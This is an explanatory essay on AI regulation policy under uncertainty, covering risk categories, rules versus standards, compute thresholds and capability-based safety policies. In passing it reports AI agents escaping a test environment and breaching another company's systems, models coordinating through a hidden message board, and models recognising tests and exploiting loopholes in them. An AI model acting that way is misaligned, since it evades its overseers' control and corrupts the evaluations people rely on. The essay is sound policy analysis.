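# Whether AI regulation can be written before the risks are well understood

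## What it means to know a risk and to write a rule

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposed laws for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. These models can write text and software, answer expert questions and, when their developers connect them to the right tools, use a computer on their own. Developers train them on huge numbers of examples instead of writing out their behaviour by hand, and learn much of what a model can do, and how it fails, only once it exists. Legislators disagree about whether they can write sound rules for these models yet.

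White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that act with limited human oversight) escaped their testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on frontier models, is dated 22 July. By 24 August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing to add language on containment (measures that keep a model inside its test environment), according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Subramanyam could draft that language because the failure had already happened, but legislators have no incident to draft from for kinds of failure that have not yet occurred.

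### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which ordinary speech often treats as the same thing. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Knight gave the example of a champagne producer who cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows that a nearly constant share of them will, and so can treat the loss as an ordinary cost of business. Under uncertainty, people can name the outcomes but have no sound way to assign probabilities to them, usually because there is no set of similar cases to count. Later writers on science policy, including Andy Stirling, added a third condition, ignorance, in which nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes.

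A single frontier model can present all of these at once. Suppose a company tests a customer-service model on 10,000 past enquiries and finds that it invents a refund policy in 40 of them. The company can then expect about 4,000 invented policies in next year's million enquiries and budget for them. This is risk, and the estimate depends heavily on next year's enquiries resembling the past ones.

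AI help with making biological weapons is a case of uncertainty, because we can name the outcome but don't know how often it would occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, records that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. It is also hard to judge how far the practical barriers to making such a weapon would still stop a novice with good advice.

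Examples of ignorance can be identified only in hindsight, because an outcome that someone has named in advance no longer qualifies. The Hugging Face breach revealed a possible example. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company detected this only after the breach. Researchers had long worried in general terms about AI systems coordinating with one another, but a regulator listing mandatory checks that spring would probably not have included a check for this.

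These words describe what people know, so a hazard can move from one category to another as evidence comes in. They also reveal an ambiguity in the demand that regulators wait until they understand the risks. Someone who demands this may want probabilities for known dangers, which can sometimes be estimated by patient counting. Or they may want assurance that there are no other dangers, and it's far from clear what evidence could show that.

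### Kinds of rule

With a fixed rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, the legislature decides in advance what the law requires. An open standard uses general terms, such as "drive with reasonable care", and a court or regulator works out what they require when a case arises. Somebody has to work out what the law demands in either case, and the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the difference is whether this happens before or after people act.

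Rules also differ in what they control. A substantive rule limits what developers may build or do, while a process rule governs how they work, for example by requiring them to test, document and report. Either kind can be fixed or open, so a legislature worried only about models that help attackers break into computer networks could write at least four different requirements. The wording here is invented for illustration.

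| | Fixed rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantive** | No developer may release a model that completes more than 20 of the 100 tasks in the regulator's network-intrusion test. | No developer may release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of helping an attacker. |
| **Process** | A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must run the regulator's network-intrusion test and report the score 30 days before release. | A developer must take reasonable care to find out whether its model could help an attacker, and must keep a record of how it did so. |

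The ban on models that complete more than 20 tasks makes sense only if there is reason to think that danger begins near 20. The duty to run the same test and report the score makes sense even if no one knows which score is dangerous, as long as the test is worth running. Where the law says "unreasonable" or "reasonable", the legislature leaves developers, regulators and judges to decide what qualifies. They may know no more than the legislature did, but they will be deciding later and about a particular model.

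Both of the fixed rules contain a threshold, a measured value at which a duty begins to apply, and both thresholds measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the risk itself. A test score is a proxy for what an attacker could do with the model. The number of operations, or arithmetic steps, performed during training is easier to count but is a more distant proxy, because it does not directly measure what an attacker could do. The original FRONTIER Act used the operation count. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary on the bill, explains that any developer training a model past 10²⁶ operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would have further duties, including an annual independent audit.

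Real bills mix these types, sometimes within one sentence. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Those thresholds are fixed, but the risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which is an open standard, and the incident must involve the model doing something on a list, such as assisting with a chemical or biological weapon. A developer could argue that, despite its exact figures, the definition excludes a failure nobody had imagined, because that failure was neither foreseeable nor on the list.

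In September senators were debating whether to impose a "duty of care" by letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That is an open standard. The AI Kill Switch Act is a substantive rule. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Lawmakers can require this capability without knowing which failure will make a shutdown necessary. But somebody has to notice the failure in time, and OpenAI took months to notice the message board.

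### How developers test a model

An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The simplest is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. To test hacking, researchers hide a file in a sealed-off computer network, called a sandbox. The model issues commands until it reaches the file or a set limit, and software repeats the test many times and counts the successes. Red-teamers act as attackers and try to get past the model's refusals, for example by rephrasing a forbidden request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do the same task with and without the model. The developer then weighs the results against its safety framework, a document describing how it plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

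A score from such a test describes the model under test conditions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. They add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. These problems also affect process rules, which otherwise seem like the modest option. Reviewers of OpenAI's proposed blueprint for federal regulation objected in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that its central duties, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods and documents that "do not yet exist". A legislature can require a test without knowing what it will find, but someone has to know how to run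 it.

### Two dilemmas about timing

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do nothing or do harm. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed. They do not recommend a policy, and they stress that the evidence is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities.

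Their own survey shows how quickly such evidence becomes outdated. It came out in February 2026 and covered work published before December 2025. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Hugging Face breach did not meet that definition, but within months of the survey's publication, lawmakers were dealing with agents that had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

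David Collingridge gave an older formulation of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change its course easily but cannot foresee the effects that would justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, industries, habits and other technologies have come to depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and advised decision-makers to prefer choices that would be easy to correct if they turned out wrong.

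Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma, which people often treat as one, both involve knowledge that arrives late, but they differ in what becomes harder to change over time. In Collingridge's dilemma, it is the technology. In the evidence dilemma, acting early risks creating a rule that becomes hard to change, and acting late risks harm in the meantime, even if the technology remains easy to change. Waiting is also less useful in the evidence dilemma. A regulator who acts late in Collingridge's dilemma at least understands the technology, whereas one who waits for good evidence about a frontier model may find that developers have already replaced it.

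The difference shows up in how companies release models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, so Collingridge's problem is mild at first and grows as customers build their businesses on the model. The evidence dilemma, however, exists from the first day. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's internal numbers for anyone to download and cannot recall them, so the chance to change course ends at release, however strong or weak the evidence is.

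### The dispute in late 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 people signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

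Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only one of the plan's three steps is a commitment, which is that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two are requests to everyone else. OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted a legal pause on the most advanced development and a new federal agency, and announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

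David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct a "hoax", White reported. Sacks added that existing regulations already hold companies responsible for harmful tools, and that any new federal law must be one that "actually makes sense". Vice President JD Vance opposed a "one-world governance structure" and told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", or else build the defences against it. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that would handle a bill, thought it naive to expect China to follow American restraint. Only some of these objections depend on how well the risks are understood. Guthrie's would stand even if everyone understood them perfectly. Lack of knowledge can also be a reason to delay either the models or the law. Amodei wants to slow the development of models until understanding catches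 up, while someone who doubts that anyone can yet write a sensible law will want to delay legislation.

The administration chose an accord with the AI industry over legislation. It announced the accord on 29 September alongside an executive order, and Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By that day, Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had asked the Senate for binding government standards, arguing that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. The accord is still nonbinding, but it now includes deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety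 auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious AI bills in Congress as of 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation programme and the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Congress has passed none of them, and any it does not pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. One of them, Representative Sara Jacobs, described it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,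 2026). The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

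## The argument that fixed rules assume known limits

A law that its sponsors have "built to adapt" can still contain fixed rules, and many critics of AI regulation think nobody can yet write good ones for frontier models. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. A fixed rule marks a boundary between what is acceptable and what is not.
2. The boundary does good only if it lies near the point where harm begins.
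3. For frontier AI, nobody knows where that point is.
4. A misplaced rule is costly and hard to repeal.

The conclusion is that legislators should not write fixed rules for frontier AI yet. Few critics state all four premises, and critics disagree about how much law the conclusion rules out.

### How much law the critics would rule out

The most sweeping version comes from Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. On the firm's own show, a16z presented the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who argued that governments were rushing to regulate AI before they fully understood it, and that existing laws may already deal with many of the risks. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, takes a similar line. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, wrote that the United States should depart from its existing regulation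 only once it understands the "marginal risks" of AI. In the meantime Casado and two colleagues would regulate harmful uses and leave the development of models alone, a position they set out in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*

Two legal scholars, Dickinson and Frazier (2025), come close to this position in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, where they write that "doing nothing may be the best option of all". They would leave most AI harms to the common law, which judges build up case by case and which courts already use to decide whether a product was defective or its maker careless. Where the common law leaves a real gap, they would accept a narrow and temporary statute.

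Other critics object mainly to far-reaching rules. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency to describe rules that officials adopt before they understand a problem or have checked that it exists. Broughel still expects regulation to be necessary in some cases, but asks its proponents to demonstrate a problem, define the outcome they want, and list and rank the alternatives. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, doubts that anyone knows enough for comprehensive regulation, but welcomes the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, because governments might need to act urgently at any point.

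### Rules that draw no line between safe and unsafe

Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a version of the argument in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. They would also have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Casado had been a particularly forceful opponent of the bill, according to Fortune (2024).

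SB 1047 covered models mainly according to how much computing their training took and what that cost. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, while a large model would face stringent standards for "even the most basic functions". He also said the bill might give the public a false sense of security. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that Newsom was faulting it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

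Both complaints can be true, because a proxy can miss dangerous cases and also catch harmless ones, as a minimum driving age does with reckless 40-year-olds and careful 15-year-olds. But the threshold in SB 1047 only determined which developers had duties. Those duties were largely to take "reasonable care" against "unreasonable" risks, so the bill left open how dangerous a model could be before its release became unlawful. A misplaced threshold of this sort still does harm, but less if crossing it triggers extra testing and paperwork rather than a ban.

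Many useful rules don't require a boundary between safe and unsafe models. Legislators can protect employees who report dangers, or require developers to disclose serious incidents, without deciding how capable a model may become. Leicht supports duties like these because they make sense whatever technical direction AI takes and help officials see which direction that is. Some outright bans don't depend on a measured limit either. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post by Bronwyn Howell for the American Enterprise Institute, points out that the EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, regardless of what an assessment of the trade-offs might find. More testing of the software would not settle whether that ban is right.

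Critics Dickinson and Frazier respond to process rules by warning that audits and disclosures produce only "the appearance of oversight" when the government lacks people who can evaluate them. They compare these documents to American environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although the Government Accountability Office found little information on the costs and benefits of the process. Their warning is a good reason to pay for competent staff before demanding the documents, but it has little to do with where harm begins.

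### Safety margins

The second premise is doubtful even for rules that do set a limit, because engineers often set limits well away from the point of failure. A lifting strap that breaks at about 5,000 kilograms may be rated for 1,000, to allow for wear and for differences between straps. Toxicologists go further, and set limits without finding the dose at which a chemical begins to harm people. They commonly take the highest dose at which test animals show no ill effect and divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others.

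Setting a safety margin therefore requires less knowledge than setting an exact limit, but it still requires some. Regulators have to measure something that makes harm more likely as it rises, and they need test results from at least one level at which nothing went wrong. They also need some reason to think that tests and real use differ by a factor of, for example, ten rather than ten thousand, which toxicologists can get from decades of experience with other chemicals. Finally, the level at which failure occurs has to stay roughly where it was during the tests.

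A regulator unsure about the hypothetical cap of 20 network-intrusion tasks out of 100 could choose 5 instead. If models with higher scores are more useful to attackers, the lower cap gives some protection. It also hinders defenders more, since they use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses, and a strict cap would keep some good security tools off the market.

But the size of the margin would be close to a guess. Customers can get more out of a released model, without changing the model itself, by connecting it to better software tools, and there is no long record of similar models from which to estimate how much more. No score on that test would have revealed the shared message board that OpenAI's models had been using during training, either.

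The second premise is therefore too strong. A limit can be useful even if it is set short of the point where harm begins, as long as regulators know which direction is more dangerous and roughly how large the danger is, and the public will accept a stricter limit than may be needed. For help with hacking, at least the direction is fairly clear. But regulators cannot set a safety margin for a failure that nobody has thought of, because they have no quantity to apply it to.

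### What regulators do not know

Howell argues in the AEI post that to manage a harm, people must be able to define it, detect it and design something that prevents or reduces it. General-purpose models have so many uses that developers cannot list every harm in advance, and a risk-management process will at best catch the kinds of harm already encountered. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and favors rules for particular uses together with insurance. Regulators might also set up a compensation fund, perhaps an international one, according to quotations from the report in HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*.

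This reasoning counts against many process rules as well as fixed limits, because a developer ordered to assess its risks will assess only the ones it can think of. Insurance has a similar problem, since insurers usually set premiums from past claims and novel harms have none. A fund that collects a levy from developers avoids the pricing problem, but it pays only after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would exhaust it. Howell accepts that where a catastrophe is possible and its probability unknown, governments should consider blocking a release once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. Howell offers no formula for judging when that point has come.

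In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower claim, about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify such a number to a sceptic. The first is to count similar events, but there are none. The second is to derive the number from a dependable theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third, and the only one left, is to rely on the forecaster's track record.

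They use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's track record doesn't help here. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. But their forecasts differ only on events less likely than 1%, and even there their scores differ only slightly. With one standard scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, and with another it would take about a trillion.

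Forecasts vary about as widely as one would then expect. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament in late 2022 in which the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median specialist forecaster at 0.38%. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restrictions would probably increase it. They would presumably answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a respectable view about government but not a finding about AI. Their calculation also concerns very rare events, so it gives no reason to distrust a count of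 how often a model invents refund policies or how many intrusion tasks it completes.

### Marginal risk and documented harm

Casado wants evidence of a new class of risk that calls for "a paradigmatic shift in policy", and gives the example of internet worms (programs that spread from computer to computer). This asks for more than evidence of "marginal risk", which researchers generally use to mean the risk that a technology adds to what people could already do without it. If 10 novices in 100 can complete a dangerous task with a search engine, and 12 can with an AI model, the marginal risk is the extra two.

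The comparison is useful because a law that denies people what a search engine will give them anyway achieves little. But the answer depends heavily on the baseline. If regulators compare each year's models only with last year's, they may allow a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. A model might also greatly increase an old kind of harm, such as fraud, without creating a new class of risk, and it is not obvious that this would count under Casado's definition.

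In December 2024 Casado wrote that the discussion of marginal risk still rested on research questions and hypotheticals. He recalled that many people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with minimal effect on security threats. That position is much harder to defend now. Besides the Hugging Face breach, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses two other OpenAI incidents, one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Each incident gives regulators a little information about where the limit lies. The models involved were capable enough to do harm, so harm begins at or below their level of ability. The incidents don't show which measurement, taken beforehand, would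 have given warning.

Less dramatic harms have a longer record. In the 2023 law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski discusses self-driving cars, recruiting software and systems that affect access to medical care. Broughel lists privacy, discrimination and misdiagnosis among the immediate risks. Lawmakers can write rules about these without knowing the limits of frontier models, and Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the month before the veto. A critic may answer that existing law already covers such harms. That could be right, but the dispute would then be about gaps in the law rather than ignorance of the technology.

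Kaminski also warns that regulating by risk can make policy decisions look technical. Even if everybody knew a diagnostic tool's error rate, patients, doctors and legislators would still have to decide how many wrong diagnoses a hospital should tolerate in exchange for faster ones. So the third premise is true of many dangers from frontier models, but it mixes missing facts with disagreement about what is acceptable, and waiting for research helps only with the missing facts.

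### How hard it is to remove a bad rule

Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky" because companies arrange their business around a new law, compliance staff come to depend on it, and inertia keeps it in place even when it works badly. A large state's mistakes can also spread to other states, as they say happened with California's flammability rule for furniture. A law may also be out of date before it takes effect. Leicht recounts how the EU AI Act's drafters first targeted particular applications of AI, added provisions for general-purpose models at the last minute, and then found that developers were improving models by having them compute for longer when answering, which thresholds based on training did not capture well.

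Lawmakers also adjusted during the same period. The EU dealt with the last of these changes partly through a code of practice, which is easier to revise than the Act. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and postponed its start the following year.

Dickinson and Frazier argue from examples and give no figures for how often legislatures revise their laws. The American record is uneven. Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, investigators could obtain e-mails without a warrant once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days, a limit that made more sense when providers seldom kept messages that long. In 2016 the House voted 419–0 to require a warrant, but the Senate did not pass the bill. By then a federal appeals court had already held that the Constitution required one. The fixed limit stayed in the law for decades after the reason for it had gone, though almost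 nobody defended it, and a court applying a general principle was the first to address the problem.

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, so a rule can't survive through inaction alone. Congress let its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse after ten years, but renewed the surveillance power known as Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Expiry dates force a decision, although a deadlocked legislature can also lose a good rule this way. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, "sunrise" clauses that delay a law until regulators can enforce it competently, and compulsory reviews of whether the law worked. They doubt that American legislators will have the patience for any of this. If they're right, the fourth premise is strong in practice, but it supports putting an expiry date on a doubtful rule at least as well as it supports having no rule.

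The damage a misplaced rule would do is also hard to estimate. Gibson and Tang at the Harvard Kennedy School discuss how to assess AI regulation when its costs and benefits are both significantly uncertain and the risk may be near-existential. Someone who doesn't know where harm begins usually doesn't know how much damage a mistake in either direction would do, so critics cannot assume that a rule set too strictly does more damage than one set too loosely.

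### When to settle what the law requires

Louis Kaplow's account of rules and standards also offers a way to choose between them. Working out a fixed rule costs more at the start, because officials must do the research. An open standard costs more each time somebody has to apply it, because companies must guess what it requires and courts must then decide. Suppose the research for a rule costs an extra amount *F*, and applying a standard costs an extra amount *c* on each of *n* occasions. Leaving aside differences in how people behave, the fixed rule is cheaper when

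*n* × *c* > *F*.

If, to use invented figures, the research for a rule costs $10 million and each dispute over a standard costs $100,000, the rule pays for itself after 100 disputes. Speed limits pass this test easily because so many people drive. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law whose content they can learn before they act, which strengthens the case for rules.

The case for fixed rules is weaker when conduct is rare or novel, because legislators may do a lot of work settling details for situations that never arise. A court or regulator that decides later can concentrate on the case that did arise and use whatever people have learned in the meantime. Building frontier models is a fairly good example of rare or novel conduct, because only a few developers do it and one generation of models may differ a lot from the last.

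But not everything about a frontier model is novel. Every developer has to decide how soon to report a serious incident, and which test records to keep and for how long. These questions recur constantly and take little work to answer, so there is good reason to settle them in advance. Kaplow's comparison is also harder to apply to catastrophic harm, because compensation or a fine after the event is little use if the damage is irreversible. For the gravest dangers, the later decision would have to come after evidence about the particular model is in but before its release, which requires a regulator with the power to decide at that point.

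Kaplow (1997), however, notes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that a general ban on releasing dangerous substances works almost like a fixed list if everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. A public body that published its methods for testing models could give developers similar guidance, and could replace that guidance the next year without new legislation.

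### The cost of leaving standards open

Under an open standard, a company that must take "reasonable care" may not know which tests a court will later think it should have run. A cautious company may hold back a useful model, while a reckless one bets that nobody will check. Large companies can pay lawyers to reduce the doubt, but small ones often can't. Casado and colleagues complain in the a16z podcast that regulatory uncertainty already discourages open-source releases and favours well-resourced companies. They are arguing against rules on development, but a vague duty of care could easily have the same effect.

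Vague duties are also hard to enforce. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the EU's reporting requirement may be part of the reason. The common law is even harder to enforce, because a court learns of a failure only if somebody notices it, traces it to a company and sues.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that policymakers begin mostly with high-level principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up the government's expertise. Some requirements could be specific rules from the start. This recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that safety practices are still immature, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, more rules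 may be preferable, according to the paper. The assumption about regulators is the most doubtful. An agency without technical staff cannot judge a developer's practices any better than it can set a limit, and under high-level principles it may accept whatever the developer proposes.

The original argument holds only against setting permanent numerical limits on what frontier models may do when legislators have no measurement that tracks the danger and no rough idea of its scale. If they have both, a limit with a margin for error and an expiry date is defensible. Fixed duties to keep records and report incidents don't require either, and neither do bans on particular uses that have already hurt people. Leicht and Newsom could accept most of this, but Sinofsky could not, and would need a separate argument that existing law is good enough.

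## Choosing what a limit should measure: computing power, capability or training loss

A limit with a safety margin needs a measurement that rises with the danger. Legislators have mostly chosen computing power, measured by the number of operations used in training. Developers have based their own policies on capability, meaning what a model can do in tests. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based on training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

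### Computing power

Developers can estimate how many operations it will take to train a standard language model before they start. They multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. In 2024, Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest version of Llama 3.1. An auditor can check such a figure against the number of chips the company used, their speed and how long they ran.

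Computing power is an attractive measure for a legislature because everyone can know before a model is built whether it will exceed the limit, and because more computing has usually produced more capable models. A high threshold also spares universities and most start-ups, which cannot afford such large training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California used the same number in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models.

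The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Above that, the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce the risk. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. SB 53 has no such exceptions, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a "frontier model" in California, however capable it is.

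Better training methods weaken both thresholds over time. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in the first year would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in the second and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in the third. By the fourth year, the computation needed would fall below the EU's threshold as well.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single training run, even if nothing restricted its research.

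Whether those models fall outside the laws depends on what counts as training. After a model learns from text, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. SB 53 counts the computing used for this stage as well as for the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. The EU counts all computing meant to improve the model before release, and an explanatory passage in the Act includes the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. Three hypothetical models show the effect of this difference.

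| | Original training | Later training | Synthetic data | Total in California | Total in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 7 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | none | 1.1 × 10²⁶, covered | 1.1 × 10²⁶, covered |
| **Model B** | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵, outside | 1.1 × 10²⁶, covered |
| **Model C** | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴, outside | 7 × 10²⁴, outside unless designated |

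If Kaplan's figures include reinforcement learning, most of the 2026 Claude models are like Model B or Model C. They would fall outside the definitions in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use the same threshold. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer in California if one of its models had passed 10²⁶, but the duty to publish a report before release applies model by model, so anything it published about the others would be voluntary.

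机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵ operations. At the hypothetical rate of progress above, this tenfold cut would restore about two years of coverage. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total computing power may therefore be a better sign that it is working at the frontier than the number of operations used to train any one of its models.

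### Anthropic's conditional rules

A limit based on capability relates more directly to the danger than one based on the number of computing operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. They then test each model for those capabilities.

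Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) describes it as an attempt to address risks that were not yet present when the company wrote it. This makes the policy a natural experiment in writing rules early. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a given capability level, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and model theft, and if it could not do so in time, it would pause training. Anthropic defined the two lower sets of safeguards, ASL-2 and ASL-3, in detail, but left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined because it did not yet know what models at that level would be like.

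The detailed part worked reasonably well. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the standard for relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

It was hard to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either, because passing a quick test of biological knowledge doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards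 anyway. In effect, the condition had changed from "the model can do this" to "we cannot show that the model can't", which is much easier to apply when tests are poor.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), reports a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the trial randomly divided 153 novices between a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but chance could explain each of these differences.

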